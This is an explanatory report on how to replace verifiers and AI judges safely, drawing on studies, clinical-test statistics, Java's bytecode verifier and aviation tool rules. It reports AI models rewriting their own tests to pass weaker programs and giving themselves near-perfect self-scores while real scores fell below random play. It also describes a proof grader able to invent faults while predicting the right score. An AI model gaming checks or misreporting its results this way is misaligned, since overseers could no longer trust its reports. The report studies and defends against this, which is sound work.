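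Seven models each played five games. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 of them scored below random play. On Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human 30.5, GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect 1.00, but its real score was 7.4.

Some models never found a good strategy. Others found one but then overwrote it with a worse program, and their tests changed to match. In one run, the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, while its real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2.

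Guo and colleagues compared the unprotected loop with five alternatives:

- **Stricter tests only.** The model may strengthen its tests but not weaken them.
- **Trivial baseline.** The new program must beat a trivial one in a check that the model wrote.
- **Self-test gate.** The model's own tests decide whether a new version replaces the old one. If they reject it, the system keeps the old program and tests.
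- **Hidden audit.** A fixed procedure plays the old and new programs on hidden games and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The model learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected its program.
- **Audit with scores.** This is the same audit, but the model also sees the scores.

The table gives real scores on Breakout. Each is the average of three runs, followed by half the gap between the best and worst run.

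| Model | Unprotected | Stricter tests only | Trivial baseline | Self-test gate | Hidden audit | Audit with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
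| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The hidden audit had the highest average for every model, though for one model it tied with the version that shows scores. But there were only three runs, and the ranges are wide. Judging from the figures, Gemini-3-Flash's worst audited run beat its best unprotected one. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao, the ranges of the audited and unprotected runs overlapped.

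The conditions in this table also didn't all allow the same number of attempts. A smaller comparison, with four models, gave every condition the same number. The average real score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The self-test gate uses no outside evidence, yet it achieved about 80% of the audit's gain, so most of the benefit here seems to come from being able to keep the old version.

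On three other games, the audit improved the average in nine of 12 comparisons and tied in two. One of the nine is doubtful because the paper gives two unprotected scores for GPT-5.5 on MsPacman, 779 and 879, and the audited score of 801 falls between them.

### Replacing the tests but not the program

In these experiments the program and its tests changed together, and the audit scored only the program. An audit of this kind protects the work a verifier judges, but not the verifier. If a model weakened its tests and left the program alone, the program's audit score would stay about the same and the audit would accept the change.

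A team that replaces only a verifier can still use the same design, with hidden test cases in place of hidden games. If the team rejects the new verifier, it keeps the old one. Scoring is the hard part, because people have to supply the correct verdicts for the test cases, whereas an Atari game calculates the real score of any program.

Even a good hidden audit can make mistakes. In one run, the audit accepted a new program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8.

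### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade natural-language mathematical proofs without reference solutions.

1. An earlier model wrote proofs for contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones.
2. The grader learned to write a criticism of each proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.
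3. This reward had a loophole, because the grader could predict the right score while inventing faults. Mathematicians therefore rated some of its criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
4. The grader's scores became the reward for training a model to write proofs.

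As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and labelling the proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the grader assess each proof many times. Whenever the grader reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the criticism several times, and the majority result determined whether it was valid. A proof received the lowest score that enough valid criticisms supported, or 1 if no criticism was valid. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

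Grading a proof repeatedly catches faults that the grader sometimes detects. If it detects a certain fault 10% of the time, 64 independent attempts will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the grader never detects some kind of fault, a proof with only that kind of fault gets a score of 1 however many times it is graded, and the next grader is trained on that label.

The table shows which results are independent evidence about the grader.

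| Result | Who decided | Independent of the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its scores on held-out early proofs | Mathematicians | Yes |
| Average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | The meta-verifier, which also supplied the training reward | No |
| Labels in the last two rounds | The grader and meta-verifier | No |
| The new model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems | The grader | No |
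| Scores on contest problems | Mathematicians | Yes |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is especially weak, because only the new model was trained to satisfy this grader. Shao and colleagues also report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. These checks are independent evidence, but the paper doesn't give a rate of agreement.

The contest results are much better evidence. The final model wrote and graded its own proofs, and mathematicians then scored the ones it rated highest. They judged 20 of 24 problems fully solved, including 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Each of the 20 proofs had passed 64 checks by the model. On the unsolved problems, the model typically found the real faults in its proofs. Even if it passed no wrong proofs in this test, a sample of 20 correct ones is compatible with up to 14% of the proofs it passes on similar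 problems being wrong.

Before this training, a model that had to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call it correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws.

### Testing a verifier that has no tests

*Veritas* uses a coding agent to write a verifier for each task. A coding agent normally checks its work by running tests, but this one has nothing to test on, because the attempts that the verifier will judge don't exist yet and the agent cannot see a reference solution.

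Veritas can still find one attempt that is sure to be wrong, such as leaving the task untouched, and it runs the new verifier on that attempt. If the verifier crashes or accepts the attempt, the agent gets one chance to write another verifier, which replaces the first only if it passes the same check. The agent also follows nine written rules. One is that a correct solution must pass even if it looks different from the expected one.

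One task was to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files included a placeholder program that always returned the centre of the plate. A verifier from an ordinary coding agent only checked that each answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points, which let it test the program without the correct answers for the real inputs. The placeholder failed at the first point.

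The researchers compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. They first tested the official verifiers on attempts of known correctness, such as the reference solution, an empty attempt and a solution with one step missing. On 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official verifier rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one slightly wrong attempt. They removed tasks and attempts on which the official verdict was unreliable.

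The next table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A missing verdict counts as wrong. All the systems used the same language model.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Veritas | Best of seven other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 |
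| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas led on all four benchmarks, but most of its results come from one run per system. Two runs of one competitor on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead there. With GPT-5.6-sol as the underlying model, OpenAI's own coding tool did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

The main errors were false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The built-in check can't detect false rejections because it uses only a wrong attempt. A team replacing an existing verifier can usually also test the new one on past submissions that people know were good.

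The same audit covered an AI judge that scores 500 tasks in another benchmark, MCP-Atlas. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, even with its randomness setting at zero. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. A team can run both checks on its own judge without collecting new labels.

### How many human labels a judge can save

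True labels are expensive, so a team might ask an AI judge to supply most of them and use a few human labels to correct its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the true score and the judge's score. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of true labels needed for a given precision falls by a factor of at most

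1/(1 − *ρ*²).

They then show that *ρ*² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model succeeds at its task. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

The theorem applies to replacing a yes-or-no verifier. The new verifier's true score on a change is 1 if its verdict is right. If the old verifier is the judge, it gives the new one a score of 1 when their verdicts match. The two scores agree exactly when the old verifier is right, so the theorem's condition is that the old verifier is at least 50% accurate but no more accurate than the new one.

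In the example of 100 proposed changes, the old verifier is right on 80, the new one on 89, and both on 77. They agree on 85. This gives

*ρ*² = (0.77 − 0.89 × 0.85)² / (0.89 × 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.015.

Estimating the new verifier's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point would take 979 true labels. Using the old verifier as well would reduce that to about 965, or to about 802 if the two verifiers' errors were independent.

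The theorem assumes that scores are yes or no, that the team samples cases at random, and that its estimate is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box. Better sampling might save somewhat more, although in experiments by Dorner and colleagues it rarely exceeded a factor of two at the frontier. The limit is also higher for a judge that is better than the model it judges, rising from 2 to 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many errors.

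The limit is on how accurately a team can measure the new verifier. It doesn't apply if the team only wants to know which verifier is right more often, because labelling the 15 disagreements is enough.

### Language models make the same mistakes

If one judge isn't enough, a team might use several from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In one set of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even with different developers and designs.

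Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, grading other models against the judges' own answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked them wrong on questions it had got wrong. An old AI judge could underrate a better replacement for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Across nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's score for it was 0.84. Accurate models resemble one another, which explains some of this correlation, but the link remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions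 of the questions, which have known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were also more alike.

More recent models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies. Statisticians often estimate that a panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth 1.9, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.4. The paper also reports 1.9 for six leading judges. Adding five models with public weights raised this to 3.8, because judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels levelled off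 at the equivalent of about two to three independent judges.

These measurements come from benchmark questions, not from decisions about which changes to accept. If false acceptances had the same correlation of 0.42, the earlier formula implies that two judges that each wrongly accept 1% of bad changes would both accept about 0.43% of them, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. A team choosing a second judge should measure shared errors on its own labelled cases, because judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

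### When checking is easier than producing

AI judges may still be useful because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model that we trust might be able to check a stronger model's work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve hard mathematics problems and then check their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

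But this is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would be right on exactly the steps that were correct, and its two shares would be equal. The result shows that the models did better than such a judge, but not that they caught most errors.

Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a task to produce two networks with different structures. Anyone can do this by drawing two networks with different numbers of connections, but checking whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure may take much more work. Similarly, an agent may easily write a harmless change, but a verifier has to recognise every kind of harmful change.

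Weaker judges sometimes appear to match stronger ones because both do poorly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the difference between weak and strong verifiers shrank when they judged the work of stronger models. Both were worse at spotting wrong answers from these models, so neither helped much.

A weaker judge is most useful when the stronger one has to point to something specific. Shao and colleagues found it easier to check whether a reported fault was real than to find faults from scratch. Suppose an old judge accepts a change and a new one rejects it, naming a line that deletes a test. A weaker judge, or a person, can look at that line and confirm that the old judge wrongly accepted the change. If the new judge instead accepts a change that the old one rejected, it can answer the old judge's stated objection, but it cannot point to anything that shows the change has no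 other faults, so the team still needs true labels for a sample of those changes.

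## Resolving disagreements and deciding when to switch

A cross-check produces a list of submissions on which the two verifiers disagree. The team has to find out why, and decide which verdict takes effect in the meantime.

A team can't use either verifier's verdict to settle a disagreement between the old verifier and the new one. Always accepting the old verifier's verdict would count every correction by the new one as an error, so no improvement could pass, while always accepting the new verifier's verdict would let it validate itself. Either verifier can still supply evidence that people or a simpler program can check, such as a failing test or a certificate.

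| Cause of the disagreement | Evidence that settles it | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| The old verifier is wrong | A test that the accepted change fails, or a certificate for the rejected one | Looks for past submissions with the same fault |
| The new verifier is wrong | The same kinds of evidence, against the new verifier | Fixes it and restarts the comparison |
| The specification is silent | Both verdicts are compatible with everything in it | Asks the people responsible for the specification to decide |
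| One verifier ran out of time or memory | It reaches a verdict when rerun with higher limits | Compares that verdict, and considers separately whether the limit is acceptable |

AWS could skip most of this sorting because its standard was the old engine's behaviour.

A verifier run that doesn't finish gives no verdict. In November 2026, Lean's official kernel ran out of time on two cases in the Lean Kernel Arena that a development version of the same kernel accepted. In live use, a gate should still refuse a submission that it cannot finish checking, because otherwise a proposer could get bad changes through by making them slow to check. But the team should record these refusals separately, because running out of time doesn't show whether the submission is good.

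### When the specification is silent

One of the Arena's 30 unsettled cases concerns Lean types that take a parameter and refer to themselves in their own definitions. A direct self-reference must keep the parameter the same. In the test case, the self-reference is inside another type and uses a fixed value instead of the parameter.

While Lean's developers were fixing the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, a programmer pointed out that the fix didn't cover this case. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, a correct checker should enforce the rule here too. But nobody has derived a contradiction from this definition, and the kernel already rejects a similar one that looks more dangerous, so the Arena allows either verdict.

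In August, the official kernel accepted the definition and the development version rejected it. By 28 November, the official kernel rejected it too. Of the 36 entries in the Arena on that date, 17 accepted it, 17 rejected it and two declined. Even a large majority wouldn't have settled the matter, since many of the checkers' developers may have copied one another's work or the official kernel. Someone with authority over Lean's rules has to decide whether the definition is valid, and write the answer down, before either verdict can count as an error.

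Until then, rejecting is usually safer, except when users already depend on the case, because a team can accept a submission later more easily than it can undo an acceptance. The team should also avoid calling a disagreement "unsettled" just because the answer would count against the new verifier. One way to avoid this is to have someone sort the cases without knowing which verifier gave which verdict.

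### The bias from examining only disagreements

In the example of 100 proposed changes, examining only the disagreements made the new verifier look more accurate than it was. Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis.

Suppose 1,000 submissions are bad. Both verifiers reject 860, each rejects another 40 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 60. The new verifier catches 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. If the team investigates only the disagreements, it never discovers that the 60 that both accepted are bad. It counts 940 bad submissions, of which the new verifier caught 900, and reports a catch rate of 95.7%.

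The method favors the new verifier even when the investigation is worthless. If the team took the old verifier's verdicts as correct, the new one would seem to catch 860 of 900 bad submissions, or 95.6%. If the team instead settled each of the 80 disagreements by tossing a coin, it would on average declare bad 20 of the 40 submissions that only the old verifier rejected and 20 of the 40 that only the new one rejected. The new verifier would then seem to catch 880 of 900, or 97.8%. The rate rises because the new verifier's apparent errors are all cases where it disagrees with the old one, so reopening only those cases can remove apparent errors but can't add any.

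Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, used a published example to show that the method's bias can be large enough to matter to doctors. Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should play no part in determining who is ill, whereas in discrepant analysis its results determine which patients get a further test.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* compares a new test for another bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, with an existing laboratory method on 58 samples. The new test seemed to detect 10 of 11 infections (91%) and correctly identify 45 of 47 uninfected samples (96%). The two methods disagreed on three samples. After the researchers retested disagreements with another method, both figures rose to 100%. The final table is hard to reconcile with the first because it has one sample fewer in total and 14 infected samples,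 although only 13 had tested positive by either method.

*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives this kind of retesting as an example of how bias enters a study, but researchers still do it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 disagreements, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved" to 95.3%. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers took a better approach by investigating the disagreements and publishing what they found without changing the original performance figures.

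To measure the real error rate, a team has to follow the FDA's advice and sample the agreements too. The sample must be large, because shared false acceptances are rare among the submissions that both verifiers accept. Suppose there are 9,000 good submissions besides the 1,000 bad ones, and neither verifier rejects any of the good ones. Both verifiers then accept 9,060 submissions, of which 60 are bad. A random sample of 100 of these has a 51% chance of containing no bad submissions.

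If a sample of 1,000 turned up seven bad submissions, the team would estimate that there were 63 in all and that the new verifier catches about 90% of bad submissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 93%. The team can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by sampling risky submissions more heavily, such as those that touch the gate's own tests, and weighting the results to correct for this.

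### Estimating error rates without right answers

The Hui–Walter method (1980) is designed to estimate both verifiers' error rates without knowing the right answer for any submission. The team runs both verifiers on two groups of submissions, such as changes from experienced staff and changes from an AI agent. For each group, it measures the share of submissions that both accept, that only the old one accepts, and that only the new one accepts. The share that both reject follows from these three, so the two groups give six independent numbers.

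There are also six unknowns: each verifier's false acceptance rate, each one's false rejection rate, and the share of bad submissions in each group. The team can usually solve for all six, under these assumptions:

- The verifiers' errors are independent among good submissions and among bad ones.
- Each verifier has the same error rates in both groups.
- The groups contain different shares of bad submissions.
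- Both verifiers do better than chance. Otherwise a second solution, with "good" and "bad" swapped, fits just as well.

The method is easiest to understand when neither verifier rejects good submissions. Everything the new verifier rejects is then bad, so the team can treat those submissions as a sample of bad ones and count how many the old verifier also rejects. In the example, the old verifier rejects 860 of the 900 submissions that the new one rejects, which suggests that the old verifier catches 95.6% of bad submissions.

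It really catches 90%. The estimate is wrong because the errors aren't independent. Independent verifiers with these error rates would share 10 false acceptances, but these two share 60. The full method gives the same 95.6% for each verifier, and its equations fit the data exactly, so the team would have no sign of the error. Adding a third or fourth group wouldn't reveal it in this example either.

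The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful too. An agent that searches for whatever passes may submit more bad changes than the staff do, and those changes may be harder to catch. Separately written verifiers often share errors, so the method is a poor substitute for examining a sample of the agreements. It is more useful for checking whether that sample's results are plausible.

### Whose verdict counts in the meantime

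Live submissions still need verdicts during the investigation. Suppose the old verifier wrongly accepts 2% of bad submissions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, while the new one's rates are 1% and 5%. The table compares four rules for deciding these verdicts, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.3 between the two verifiers' errors of each kind.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | False acceptances at 0.3 | False rejections at 0.3 |
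|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old verifier alone | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| New verifier alone | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Both must accept | 0.02% | 14.5% | 0.44% | 12.5% |
| Either may accept | 2.98% | 0.5% | 2.56% | 2.5% |

If the verifiers' errors are independent, requiring both to accept lets through 0.02% of bad submissions (2% × 1%) and rejects 14.5% of good ones, since both accept only 85.5% (90% × 95%). Correlation makes false acceptances 22 times as common, which removes much of the benefit of requiring both.

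The best rule depends on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 submissions are bad and the verifiers' errors are independent. Compared with using the new verifier alone, requiring both verifiers to accept rejects about one more bad submission and 85.5 more good ones. This is worthwhile if one false acceptance does at least as much harm as about 87 false rejections. Requiring only one verifier to accept lets in 40.5 more good submissions and about two more bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does less harm than about 20 false rejections.

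These calculations use the new verifier's error rates, which the team is still trying to establish. Requiring both verifiers to accept is safe even when those rates are unknown, because this rule can't accept anything that the old verifier alone would have rejected. The worst a faulty new verifier can do is block good submissions. The rule is therefore defensible whenever false acceptances are hard to undo and proposers can wait.

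If approval from either verifier is enough to accept a change, a new verifier that accepts everything will let everything in. That rule makes sense only when acceptances are easy to reverse, when a later check catches the bad ones, or when the team already has good evidence that both verifiers are sound. It is a bad choice for a gate that checks changes to its own code, because one false acceptance can lead to more false acceptances.

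The team could also send every disagreement to a reviewer. With the same figures and independent errors, reviewers would see 129 of every 1,000 submissions. If the reviewers were always right, false acceptances would fall to 0.02% and false rejections to 0.5%. But only about three of the 129 would be bad, so a tired reviewer who approved everything would still be right 98% of the time. The system would then accept any submission that either verifier accepted.

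### How Java replaced its bytecode verifier

Java programs usually reach a computer as class files, which contain instructions called bytecode. The Java virtual machine, the program that runs them, checks each file first because it may not have come from a trustworthy compiler. These checks include whether each instruction receives values of the right type.

The old verifier inferred the type of value each variable would hold at each point in the code. The new one reads type annotations that come with the file and checks that the instructions fit them. The annotations are certificates, so the compiler that produces them doesn't need to be trustworthy.

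*Chapter 4. The class File Format*, in Oracle's Java SE 22 specification, describes how a class file's version number determines which verifier decides.

| Class-file version | Which verifier decides | Rule in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | The old one | Old verifier alone |
| 50 | The new one, but if it rejects the file, the virtual machine may try the old one | Either may accept, if the virtual machine uses the fallback |
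| 51 and above | The new one | New verifier alone |

The fallback protected valid programs from false rejections. Many tools alter bytecode after compilation, and if a tool didn't update the annotations, the new verifier would reject otherwise valid code. The fallback gave the makers of these tools time to adapt. Oracle expected the second check to make such files slower to load, and saw this as a useful incentive to fix the tools. A virtual machine that used the fallback had to use it for every version 50 file that the new verifier rejected.

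Because of the fallback, the old verifier could still wrongly accept files labelled version 50 or lower. Each file states its own version, so an attacker who knew of a fault in the old verifier could choose a label that sent the file to that verifier, and the new verifier's soundness would not prevent this.

Java 7 also at first used the fallback for class file versions above 50, where it should not have applied, according to a bug report from OpenJDK, the project that develops the main open-source version of Java. The developers fixed this and applied the fix to earlier releases. A team that removes a fallback should test that it is gone, using a submission that only the old verifier accepts.

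The specification allowed virtual machines to use the fallback "only for a limited time" but never gave a date. For Java 13, developers proposed retiring the setting that turned the fallback off, reasoning that OpenJDK users probably never changed it. Version 50 files would then always be able to fall back. OpenJDK (2022) proposed closing one corner case, in which a version 50 file has a particular kind of invalid annotation. A later OpenJDK report treats the loss of the fallback under a new option as a bug. Even without the fallback, virtual machines for ordinary computers must still include the old verifier to handle files below version 50.

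Another OpenJDK report shows how easily people can misread a disagreement. A user gave the same code two version numbers. The virtual machine rejected it as version 51 but ran it as version 46, and the user concluded that the machine didn't check old files carefully. But the version 46 listing contains no type annotations. If the version 51 file had none either, the new verifier may have rejected it for that reason alone. A third implementation also rejected the version 46 file, because the code mixes initialized and uninitialized values. This rejection is more useful because someone can look up whether the specification forbids that.

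A team could copy the Java design by letting old submissions keep the old rules. But the team should assign the version rather than let the proposer do so, and should set a date after which no new submission can use the old verifier.

### A staged switch

A team can limit what a faulty new verifier could do by giving it authority gradually:

1. The team fixes the criteria and test cases before seeing the new verifier. Otherwise it may settle on whatever the verifier happens to pass. If an unsound verifier has a 5% chance of meeting any one of ten independent criteria, it has a 40% chance of meeting at least one.
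2. The new verifier runs as a shadow, so the team can fix its obvious mistakes cheaply.
3. Both verifiers must accept. The new verifier's rejections now matter, and proposers will complain about the wrong ones. Its false acceptances still do no harm unless the old verifier shares them.
4. The new verifier decides alone, while the old one runs as a shadow and stays ready for use. Only now can a submission get through that the old verifier would have stopped.
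5. The team retires the old verifier on a date that it chose in advance, unless the evidence gives a reason to wait.

Joint use also provides evidence that shadow testing can't, because an agent that learns from verdicts begins adapting to the new verifier while the old one still protects the system. But the agent gets no reward for a change that only the new verifier accepts, so it has little reason to look for such changes until the new verifier is used alone. The team should therefore watch most closely just after that switch.

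Switching back to the old verifier doesn't undo what the new one accepted. With the error rates used above, the new verifier would accept about 86 of every 1,000 submissions that the old one would have rejected, and about one of the 86 would be bad. If the old verifier is still running as a shadow, the team has a list of these submissions and can recheck them first. The old verifier, the list and the means of switching back must all be protected from any change that the new verifier can accept, because one bad change could otherwise prevent the team from switching back.

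Someone who didn't build the new verifier should approve each step. Its builders may judge the results by their own misreading of the specification, and they usually want it to succeed. If an AI agent built it, another copy of the same model isn't an independent approver. The approver needs the power to stop the switch and enough time to examine cases the builders didn't select.

Running both verifiers during the transition takes more computing time, and requiring both to accept raises false rejections from 10% to 14.5% with the figures above. If the old verifier has a serious known fault, a long transition prolongs the team's exposure to it, so the team may reasonably shorten the shadow stage and move sooner to requiring both to accept.

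### Aviation's rules for verification tools

Aviation regulators face a similar question when a company wants to use a software tool to check code that will run on an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the DO-330 standard for this (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The evidence required depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could do. In the table, software level A is the most critical, and tool level 1 requires the most evidence.

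| Use of the tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks software, and justifies dropping or reducing other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only checks software | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A checking tool therefore needs more evidence if a company uses its results to justify skipping other checks on critical software. The same reasoning supports switching in stages. A new verifier needs more evidence once the team stops relying on the old one than it does while both must accept.

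Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that qualifying a checking tool at level 5 requires no data about how its developers built it. The company using the tool has to define what the tool must do in its intended use and show that it does it, so it can qualify a commercial tool even if the maker won't share its records. For a verifier that attackers or AI agents will try to fool, this evidence would be weak, since it may not include the rare inputs they look for.

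Pothon also considers whether a company can use two different tools instead of qualifying one. The tools must not share code or libraries or be able to alter each other's output. Even using the same programming language may rule them out. Pothon suggests that for the most critical software, two tools qualified at level 5 might replace one qualified at level 4. But two unqualified tools earn no credit together, however different they are, because each earns none on its own.

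The arithmetic is too harsh as a description of how errors behave, and Pothon accepts that several unqualified tools may help find mistakes. It makes sense as a rule for giving credit, because nobody can multiply error rates that haven't been measured. Pothon presents the rule as a personal view, and a forum of aviation software specialists discussed the subject without reaching agreement. Some authorities have accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs, such as comparing two files.

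In aviation, too, approval applies to a particular version of a tool in a particular setting. If a company changes a qualified checking tool or the environment it runs in, the FAA expects the company to analyse the effects of the change and then verify or qualify the tool again. The old verifier's approval doesn't carry over to a new one, even if both have the same name and developers.

Certificates can reduce this work. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues prepared the evidence needed to qualify Kind 2, a program that tries to prove that a design always behaves as required. They then showed that a company could feasibly qualify a separate checker for Kind 2's certificates instead. In principle, the company could then switch to another program without qualifying it, provided the same checker could confirm that program's certificates.
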